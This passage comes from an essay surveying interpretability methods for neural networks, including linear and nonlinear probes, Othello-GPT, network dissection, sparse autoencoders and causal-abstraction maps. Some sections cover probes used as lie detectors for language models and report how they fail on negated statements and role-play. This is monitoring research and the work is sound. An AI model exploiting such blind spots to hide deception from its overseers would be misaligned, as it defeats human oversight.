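A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the current player is white. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, and no linear probe can compute it from a vector to which ownership and turn each add their own direction.

The linear colour probes were still right on 75–80% of squares, mainly because about 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and a linear probe can easily tell an empty square from an occupied one. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The linear probes' error rates were 20.4% and 25.0%, so they had probably learned almost nothing about colour.

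Nanda found that a linear probe for colour was nearly perfect when he trained and tested it only on odd moves, or only on even ones. Within each half, the turn never changes, so colour and ownership are the same concept. He speculates that the nonlinear probes had read ownership and turn separately and combined them. If he is right, their richer function class made up for colour labels that didn't match the network's own features, and their accuracy didn't show how the network describes the board.

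Changing the activations did not reveal the mistake either. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test in which one disc changes colour, this time by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square. The network's list of legal moves for the altered board contained an average of 2.72 errors with no change to the activations, 0.12 with the nonlinear probe's method and 0.10 with the linear one. Because both methods worked, the earlier success was good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but it did little to show whether the network represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

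Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a model of the physical world that computes gravity, with a neuron that represents the squared distance between two objects. A researcher who looks for distance would call this representation nonlinear, while one who knows that Newton's law uses the squared distance would look for that and call it linear. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on both the network and the label the researcher chooses.

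"Mine" and "yours" were not the only useful new labels. Linear probes could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped, with F1 scores of up to 0.97. Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, so it may use a shortcut for which nobody has yet proposed a label. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned highly similar board features. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one network, but Othello has simple rules and a known board, unlike most text.

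### Truth and the word "not"

In the Othello research, researchers could at least check the labels against the board. In research on truth, a probe can learn the wrong concept even when the label on every training example is correct.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier method that trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, which had been kept out of training. On negated versions of these sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

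These probes failed because almost every training sentence was affirmative. For affirmative sentences, "this statement is true" and "these two things go together" have the same labels, so a probe could fit them by learning either one. The half-space restriction did not cause the failure, because the probes were small neural networks with four layers.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation in terms of two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation vector that depends on truth is then roughly

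τg + τpq

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose sign depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. The product τp has a simple meaning, because it gives the truth of the sentence with "not" removed. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, so τ is 1, but p is −1 and τp is −1, as it should be for "Paris is in Australia".

Suppose that g and q are perpendicular, and that somebody trains a probe only on affirmative statements by taking the difference of averages. The probe's weights will point along g + q. A true negated statement has the vector g − q, so its score is

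(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

If g is longer than q, the probe also works on negated statements. If they have the same length, it does no better than chance on them. If q is longer, it labels true negated statements false and false ones true. The affirmative training data look the same in all three cases.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning that in nearly every pair of one true and one false sentence, they scored the false one higher. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

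The balance between the two directions changed across layers, as expected from the formula. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers g accounted for more than q. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

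Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probe failures more to the model than to the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Some of these successes may be weak because the threshold was so low, but the trend is clear. It also helps explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found in late layers of an older model, where one might have expected the general direction to dominate.

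Still, a better model does not remove the need for a second label. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Bürger and colleagues' method requires labels for whether each training sentence is true and whether it is negated. The second label lets the method separate g from q. The online summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that the resulting classifier detected lies in more realistic conversations 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

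A reader of that summary asked whether g might be a mixture of other concepts that could stop occurring together in text unlike the training data. The reply was that nobody can rule this out, because nobody can test every way the text could differ, although the direction had still worked on new topics and sentence types.

Role-play is one such change. If a model is playing a conspiracy theorist, "true" could refer to the facts or to what the character believes. In ordinary training data, the two nearly always agree. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This comparison is harder because a probe cannot do well just by detecting that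 the model is playing a character. The researchers call for training data that separate truth from the concepts that usually accompany it, which would help, but only with concepts that somebody has thought of.

### Matching units to a list of labels

Unlike probing, which starts with a label and looks for a direction, naming starts with a neuron or latent that needs a label. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated naming for image networks. They assembled pictures in which people had marked the regions belonging to about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

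The method first finds where in the pictures a unit is most active and keeps the top 0.5% of locations. It then compares these locations with the marked region for every concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = locations in both regions ÷ locations in at least one

The unit gets the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04. This is a low bar, since an IoU of 0.04 is an F1 score of only 0.08 (F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU)). Scores are low partly because of the 0.5% threshold. If a concept such as "sky" covers 10% of all locations, even a unit that is active only on sky cannot score more than 0.05.

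Bau and colleagues used the method to test whether a network's individual units are special. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and replaced them with random perpendicular mixtures of the same units. This loses no information, and a linear probe could do exactly as well afterwards. But the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Human words therefore fit the original units much better than they fit the random mixtures, which is good evidence that the labels describe something real about the units.

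How well the labels fit also depended on the layer. People judged whether each label described the image regions that activated a unit most strongly. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The first layer responds to simple colours and textures, for which the collection had few words. Bau and colleagues say that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but the collection doesn't include. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit has no clear meaning or that the collection lacks the right word.

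### Combining labels with "and", "or" and "not"

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended the language without adding any labels, by combining 1,105 basic concepts into logical formulas such as "(water or river) and not blue". They used these formulas to explain the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes.

Checking every formula is impractical. If each step adds one concept with "or", "and" or "and not", there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each step and extends only those. This leaves about 33,000 extensions to check per step.

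The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Network dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raised this to 0.12, and one with ten to 0.17. The longest formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and several similar places, but excludes football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and the single label covered only one rather odd example.

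Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 31% of the units responded to at least some unrelated things and that the other 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of these 88, the words in the formula were obviously related. Ten responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept. The remaining 28 responded to something a person could see but the words did not convey. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape" detected vertical rails, which had no label in the collection.

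This is the same failure as writing "5 or 7" instead of "odd integer". The formula fits the examples because cradles, buses and fire escapes have vertical rails, but it would be wrong about a prison window, which also has vertical bars. Logical operators can produce fragments of a missing concept, but a person looking at the pictures still has to supply the concept itself. Since the formula had raised the score, the score would have given no one a reason to look for that concept.

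The choice of basic labels also affects which units look interpretable. Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, using labels for individual words, parts of speech and how many words the sentences shared. Units with better explanations tended to be active when the network was right in the image network (a correlation of 0.31), but when it was wrong in the sentence network (−0.60). These labels can describe only crude rules, such as "the second sentence contains 'sleeping'", so the units they describe well are mostly those that follow such rules.

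Later work has addressed two of the method's limits. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula, and includes a case where beam search misses it. Like the clustering program RUMMAGE, beam search can discard the first step towards a good description because that step does not look good by itself. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends the approach beyond a fixed list of labels. This should help with a concept like "vertical rails" if someone thinks to include it.

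### Explanations written by language models

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents has too many for people to describe by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, explain that the usual solution is to give a language model some texts that strongly activate a latent and some that hardly activate it. The model then generates a description of what the first set has in common. To score the description, a language model marks which further texts fit it. The score is the agreement between these marks and the latent's activations.

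The vocabulary now includes nearly all of a natural language, but the score depends heavily on which texts the scorer uses. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of texts, and its description fits 90% of those texts and 5% of the rest.

| | Half of the test texts activate the latent | 1% of them do, as in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Texts fitting the description that activate the latent | 95% | 15% |
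| Active texts that fit the description | 90% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The description looks excellent on the balanced test, but most of the ordinary text that fits it does not activate the latent. This may partly explain why the rule for the "b" latent in Gemma did so much worse on the full vocabulary than on held-out tokens.

Labels based only on the examples that activate a latent most strongly can be too narrow, because those examples may share something that weaker ones lack. A latent for sports grounds might be most active on tennis courts, and a model given only its top examples would label it a tennis latent. Including weaker examples in both the prompt and the test of the label makes this mistake easier to catch.

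Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare latents directly with labels that people have given to images, instead of using written descriptions. For each label, their method chooses the latent that matches best, sets aside the images it accounts for, and then looks for another latent to cover the rest. It stops when an addition no longer improves the F1 score. This can reassemble a concept that training has split into subtypes. But the method joins latents with "or", whereas one of the researchers' own examples, a bird's striped belly represented by one latent for stripes and another for bellies, requires "and".

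Such a match could still be a coincidence, especially in a large dictionary, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differ in one labelled property, such as a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching latents switched on and off with it. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but do worse on the image pairs, so some of the extra matches probably reflected things that merely accompany the property. These tests are stricter than checking agreement with a written description, but a latent still gets no credit for representing something the annotators did not label.

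Instead of using a dictionary, some newer methods have a language model describe an activation vector in free text. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers two of them. Patchscopes uses the model to interpret its own activations, by placing a vector from one prompt into another prompt that asks for a description. LatentQA fine-tunes a model to describe activations in words. Both can give answers that aren't on any list of labels.

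Without a controlled test, a describing model's fluent answer is weak evidence of what a vector contains, because it may be only a plausible guess. If the vector for "Paris" produces the description "a city known for its museums", the model may have identified the city from the vector and added the museums from what it learned in training. Nonlinear probes raise the same doubt, but it is greater for a describing model, which can compute far more. A good test would be to train a network to hold a fact that its prompt never mentions, then check that the describing model reports the fact for that network but not for an otherwise similar one that lacks it.

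### Whether people need new words

In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that existing words do not fit the concepts that machines use, and that people will have to invent new ones. Zhang and colleagues cite this argument to support treating the inputs that activate a neuron as a concept, whether or not people have a name for it. On that view, a neuron that seems to respond to several unrelated things is confusing only when described in existing human words. They also cite Nick Cammarata, who argued in 2026 that such neurons often detect a single coherent pattern.

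In most of the failures described so far, existing words could have described what was missed. "Mine" and "vertical rails" are ordinary English, but the researchers had not put them on the list. There is no single word for "a b near the start", but that short phrase describes it well enough. These cases support the weaker claim that people often choose the wrong words from the ones they have.

New words would be more useful where the accurate description is long and people need it often. Mathematicians say "odd integer" because repeating "a number c for which (c − 1)/2 is an integer" would be tedious. People could also coin words for machine concepts that keep turning up in different networks.

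But understanding a new word is harder than coining it. One can call any latent "blick" and define a blick as whatever activates it. People can then refer to the concept, which may be enough for some purposes, such as asking a model for more or less of it. To understand the word, they would have to learn which new inputs are blicks. If existing words can't define it, they have to learn this from examples. Mitchell's argument then applies to them as well, so they will succeed only if they are already inclined to consider the concept.

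Zhang and colleagues found a few overlaps between latents that a language model could not describe. Researchers could show people examples from inside and outside such an overlap and ask them to classify new ones. If people learned to do this reliably but could not explain how, the overlap would be a good candidate for a new word. If they never did better than chance, the overlap might be a concept that people cannot grasp, or no unified concept at all, and naming it would not help to decide which.

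### Searching for concepts nobody has specified

Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders have done badly in several large comparisons, but point out that in each of these the researchers had named the concept beforehand. In one comparison across 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's latents did no better than classifiers trained on the original activation vectors. In another, which used 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the autoencoder, including logistic regression and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the autoencoder at making a model talk about a chosen subject.

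Peng and colleagues do not find this surprising. An autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation vector, so a classifier that uses the latents starts at a disadvantage. Someone who already has a label and labelled examples can train a probe and has little need for a dictionary.

A probe is no help to a researcher who does not know what to look for. To find which properties of a headline make people click on it, a researcher can use an autoencoder to list candidates and then check which of them predict clicks. Peng and colleagues cite work that did this for headlines and for party differences in US congressional speeches. They also cite work that used such methods to find what a language model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem.

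The argument is persuasive, though limited, and the history of Othello-GPT fits it. Nanda found "mine" and "yours" by examining individual neurons and asking what could make one of them change its behaviour on every other move, rather than by testing more labels from a list. An autoencoder might have made this easier by providing cleaner units to examine.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. "Surprise" is an ordinary word, and the discovery is that it predicts clicks. Their case for autoencoders therefore doesn't depend on new words, and it doesn't show that autoencoders can reveal concepts people have no words for. A language model still has to describe each latent before anyone can use it as a hypothesis. If the model could describe Othello positions only in terms of black and white,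 a latent for "my disc on D1" would be active on black discs half of the time and on white discs the other half. The model might well describe that latent as unrelated to whose disc it was.

A long list of candidates also makes chance findings likely. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, about 800 would pass a test at the usual 5% level even if none of them were related to clicks. Researchers can deal with this by choosing candidates on one set of headlines and testing them on another. They should test the written description as well as the latent, because the two may pick out different headlines.

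## What a richer language costs

If a linear probe or a single latent cannot express a concept, a more expressive probe may be able to. A large enough neural network, used as a probe, can draw almost any boundary in activation space, so it would rarely miss a concept because it couldn't express it. But its success is weaker evidence about the network under study, because the probe may have computed the concept itself.

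### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They used activation vectors from ELMo, a language model of 2018, and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random. If "dog" drew "adverb", then every "dog" in the data counted as an adverb. Nothing in English supports such labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure is

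selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not help. Making the hidden layer much smaller did help, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels.

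Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a lot in predicting its part of speech.

It is less clear which probe to choose when accuracy and selectivity conflict. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a neural network probe had an accuracy of 92.3% and a selectivity of −0.7, while the simplest probe had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6. Nothing in the formula determines how many points of selectivity are worth a point of accuracy.

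Random labels also test only whether a probe can memorise. A probe that multiplies its readings of two concepts, p and q, can compute their exclusive-or with just a few coefficients. Those are too few to memorise random labels for thousands of words, so the probe could be highly selective even if the network never combines p and q.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should simply use the most accurate probe they can find. If the purpose of probing is to learn how much information a vector R contains about a label T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information:

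I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one sees the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after. A probe's average loss (the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label) can never be below H(T | R), so H(T) minus this loss is a lower bound on the information the vector contains about the label. For two equally common labels, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.4 shows that the vector contains at least 0.6 bits, and a better probe with a loss of 0.1 raises this to 0.9. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

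Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by the same reasoning, the vectors of BERT, a language model from Google, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the vectors. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

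One study compared BERT's vectors with a baseline that represents each word without its context. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all eleven, but by 12% at most. So most of what a probe finds in these tasks may come from the identity of the word.

The argument is correct about information, but most people use a probe to learn what the network has already computed. They can't learn that from a measure that gives the same value for the raw text as for the network's representations.

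Later work also cast doubt on random labels as a control. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) repeated the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. It compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix to the model's input so that the model itself outputs the label.

| Method | Random labels, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, untrained copy | Real labels, untrained copy |
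|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| Neural network probe | 69.6% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Trained prefix | 74.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% |

Every method was less accurate on random labels with the untrained copy of the model than with the trained one. Training the network evidently makes random labels easier to learn, so accuracy on them doesn't measure only the probe's own ability. The two checks also differ on which method learns the most on its own. The prefix had the worst selectivity of the three on the trained model. But on the untrained copy, it did barely better on the real labels than always guessing the most common one (12.6%), while the ordinary probes did much better.

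### Usable information

One way to define ease of extraction is to fix the set of predictors that someone is able to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call such a set a predictive family, V. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y, given a vector X, is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

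Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x. (Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that the family approaches but never reaches.) The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the predictor sees no vector. If V includes every function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose three concepts p, q and r have independent directions, and each occurs in half of the inputs, independently of the others. The table gives the usable information, in bits, for logistic regression, for logistic regression with pairwise products added, and for all functions.

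| Label | Linear | Quadratic | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and q | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Exactly one of p and q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An odd number of p, q and r | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Enlarging the family from linear to quadratic gains one full bit for exclusive-or and nothing for "both p and q" or the parity of three concepts. If the network itself computes "both p and q" and stores the result in its own direction, the linear entry for exclusive-or rises to 1, while the entry for all functions stays the same. Computation can thus create usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which makes the content far easier to use even though the encrypted text already determines the plain text.

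V-information therefore measures what a richer language gains, but it is not a way to choose between languages. For a yes-or-no label, a larger family that includes the smaller one never gives less usable information, so the largest family always scores best. Usable information is also harder to estimate for a larger family. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the sample estimate and the true value, and this bound grows with the family's complexity. Even a linear probe can fit coin-toss labels on a small training set, so the estimate has to be made on texts that were not used for training.

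*Conditional probing* (2021) adds a baseline to this measure. It compares a probe that receives the baseline and the activation vector with one that receives the baseline and a list of zeros. The difference is what the vector contributes beyond the baseline. If the baseline already gives p and q, a quadratic probe can compute their exclusive-or without the vector, so the exclusive-or doesn't count toward the vector's contribution. This prevents a researcher from attributing to the network a combination that the probe could have computed from its parts, but only if the researcher knows the parts and includes them in the baseline.

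### Maps that fit any algorithm

A probe can decode information that the network never uses, so many researchers prefer to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this with interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's activity from one run into another.

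The paper's small example is a network that answers "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds these and answers "yes" if the total exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the hidden numbers (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If the first hidden number represented the first input, copying it from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would change the answer to "yes", but the total is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. Undoing the rotation before copying and restoring it afterwards gives a total of 1.88, so the answer changes as predicted. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, learns such a rotation by training. Its score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as a proposed algorithm would.

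A rotation can find only variables that the network stores linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network, under five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many inputs, as is true of text
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
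- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task

Since every input produces a distinct activation, an unlimited map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input, put the value the algorithm would have computed into one coordinate, and keep everything else in the other coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the later layers produce the required output.

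The experiments include networks that fail at the task, which the theorem does not cover. One task was to decide whether the statements "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal" are both true or both false. With a flexible map, an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately matched a small network with random weights in over 80% of swaps. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps were almost perfect on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, although these models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only after training had finished.

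In practice, flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. On the equality task, accuracy for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

The theorem resembles Mitchell's argument that a learner able to express every group cannot generalise. In both cases, a language without limits can fit any evidence, so a good fit no longer favours one description over another. Mitchell's learner could not predict new cases, but the trained maps did, as Sutter and colleagues remark, because their form and training favour some functions over others. Such a preference solves Mitchell's problem but is not enough here, because a map can generalise by learning the task itself, and its accuracy on new sentences is then weak evidence about the network.

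The maps did fail a harder test, with low accuracy on test sentences that used different names from the training sentences. This suggests testing maps on inputs that differ from the training data in a planned way, though a map that had learned a fully general rule would still pass.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem but not every false positive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, with one extra neuron that registers the subject's gender and affects nothing. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a separate direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The two subjects then have the coordinates (−2, −1) and (2, −1). If we replace the component of "man" along the diagonal, at 45 degrees to both axes, with that of "woman",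 "man" moves from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". It looks as though gender controls the verb, but the swap has connected two unrelated directions. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search with linear maps found such connections in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

There is still a good case for starting with linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and represents nonlinearly. The paper counts circular representations, such as those of the days of the week, as linear because they lie in a plane. Most of the methods used to look for nonlinear variables were themselves linear, which weakens this evidence.

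### Autoencoders on random networks

A richer dictionary can mislead in a similar way. It is trained without labels, so it can't memorise them, but with tens of thousands of latents it can contain many readable patterns even if the network has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated that latent. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave a word a new random input vector each time it appeared.

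Latents from random networks can track real regularities in the input. A random network gives the same word similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word, and "the word 'dog'" is an accurate description of it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, while most latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high score is therefore good evidence that a description fits its latent, but not that training produced the concept. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The problem may be worst for text, because words already form a sparse and readable code.

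*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one baseline, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. A third let each direction move, but by no more than about 37 degrees. These baselines came close to normal autoencoders on standard tests:

| Test | Random baselines | Normal training |
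|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Fit of written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labels from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Starting directions that happened to lie close to the network's concepts cannot explain this. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries had 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With that many uniformly random starting directions, the one nearest to any given concept is typically about 85 degrees away, so moving 37 degrees still leaves a gap of nearly 50. A dictionary can evidently pass these tests with directions far from those the network uses. We therefore can't tell from the tests whether a richer dictionary has found more of the network's concepts or just more ways to describe the same text.

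### Ways to choose a language

There is no rule for choosing the right language, but researchers can use several checks that catch different errors. For example, they can start with linear probes and expand the family of probes one step at a time, running controls at each step. If quadratic probes improve on linear ones as much for the control labels as for the real labels, the improvement isn't evidence about the concept.

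Controls work best when they target a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning lead to the correct answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might detect only position. To test this, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 and the control probes 0.55, which is good evidence that position was not the main clue. However, researchers have to think of a shortcut before they can control for it, and controlling for one doesn't rule out others.

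Description length measures complexity in bits. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied it to probes in 2020. Suppose a sender has to transmit 1,000 yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. If yes and no are equally common, sending the labels directly takes 1,000 bits. The sender could instead send a probe and then correct its mistakes, which is worthwhile only if the total is shorter. A full quadratic on the activation vectors would take far too many bits because it has millions of coefficients. A quadratic that uses only the readings of p and q has six coefficients, which take 60 bits at 10 bits each.

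This detects memorisation, because no probe can shorten the description of coin-toss labels on average. It does not show whether the network or the probe did the computation, because the exclusive-or of two readable concepts has a short description whether or not the network combines them. The length also depends on which terms are treated as basic. If these are the 4,096 raw numbers, the description must also specify the directions of p and q.

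Interventions can reveal when a network does not use a concept that a probe can read, but they can still give the wrong account of what the network stores. Geiger and colleagues found a part of one language model that behaved in every swap as if it represented whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then found that this part could be split into separate representations of the two words. In the equality task, by contrast, the network's representation of "these two items are equal" could not be split into representations of each item.

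*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists some partial protections against overcomplicated maps. One can require each variable of the algorithm to have a separate part of the system, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and change several variables at once. None of these determines which of several valid accounts explains the system best.

Researchers can test a tool against a known answer by planting concepts in the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* mixed 3,200 known directions, each standing for a concept, into vectors of length 100, with about 20 active at a time. When all the concepts were equally common, a Top-K autoencoder, which limits the number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. A variant called BatchTopK, which limits only the average number, recovered only three of the 3,200. The paper suggests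 that the stricter limit leaves training less room to find other solutions. If so, the more restricted language did better because its restriction roughly matched the data.

When some planted concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, even Top-K recovered only 43% of the concepts, nearly all of them common ones. Success with planted concepts carries over to a real network only if the network's concepts resemble the planted ones. The planted concepts in this test were independent directions that added together, so it could not detect problems with curves or exclusive-or.

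### Testing one suspected exclusive-or

Suppose someone suspects that a chatbot represents, at the end of its reply, whether the reply was a mistake. Let p be "the request was harmful" and q be "the reply was a refusal". Complying with a harmful request is a mistake, and so is refusing a harmless one, so "the reply was a mistake" is the exclusive-or of p and q.

Ordinary conversations make poor test data. If 90% of replies are correct, a probe that always outputs "no mistake" is right 90% of the time. The researcher should collect equal numbers of examples of all four combinations on the same range of topics, and use some topics only for testing.

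The next step is to train linear probes for p and q separately. If either probe fails, a failure to find the combination of p and q is little evidence that the chatbot doesn't combine them. Suppose each probe is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. Combining their answers then gives the correct label for "mistake" with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%. A quadratic classifier that uses only these two readings should do about as well, even if the chatbot never combines them, so its success would show only that p and q are each readable.

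A linear probe for "mistake" is more informative. If the vector contains only the sum of the two directions and unrelated noise, logistic regression will be right about 50% of the time, and no half-space can exceed 75%. If the probe reaches 85% on the new topics, the vector must contain something more, most likely a combination of p and q that the network has computed.

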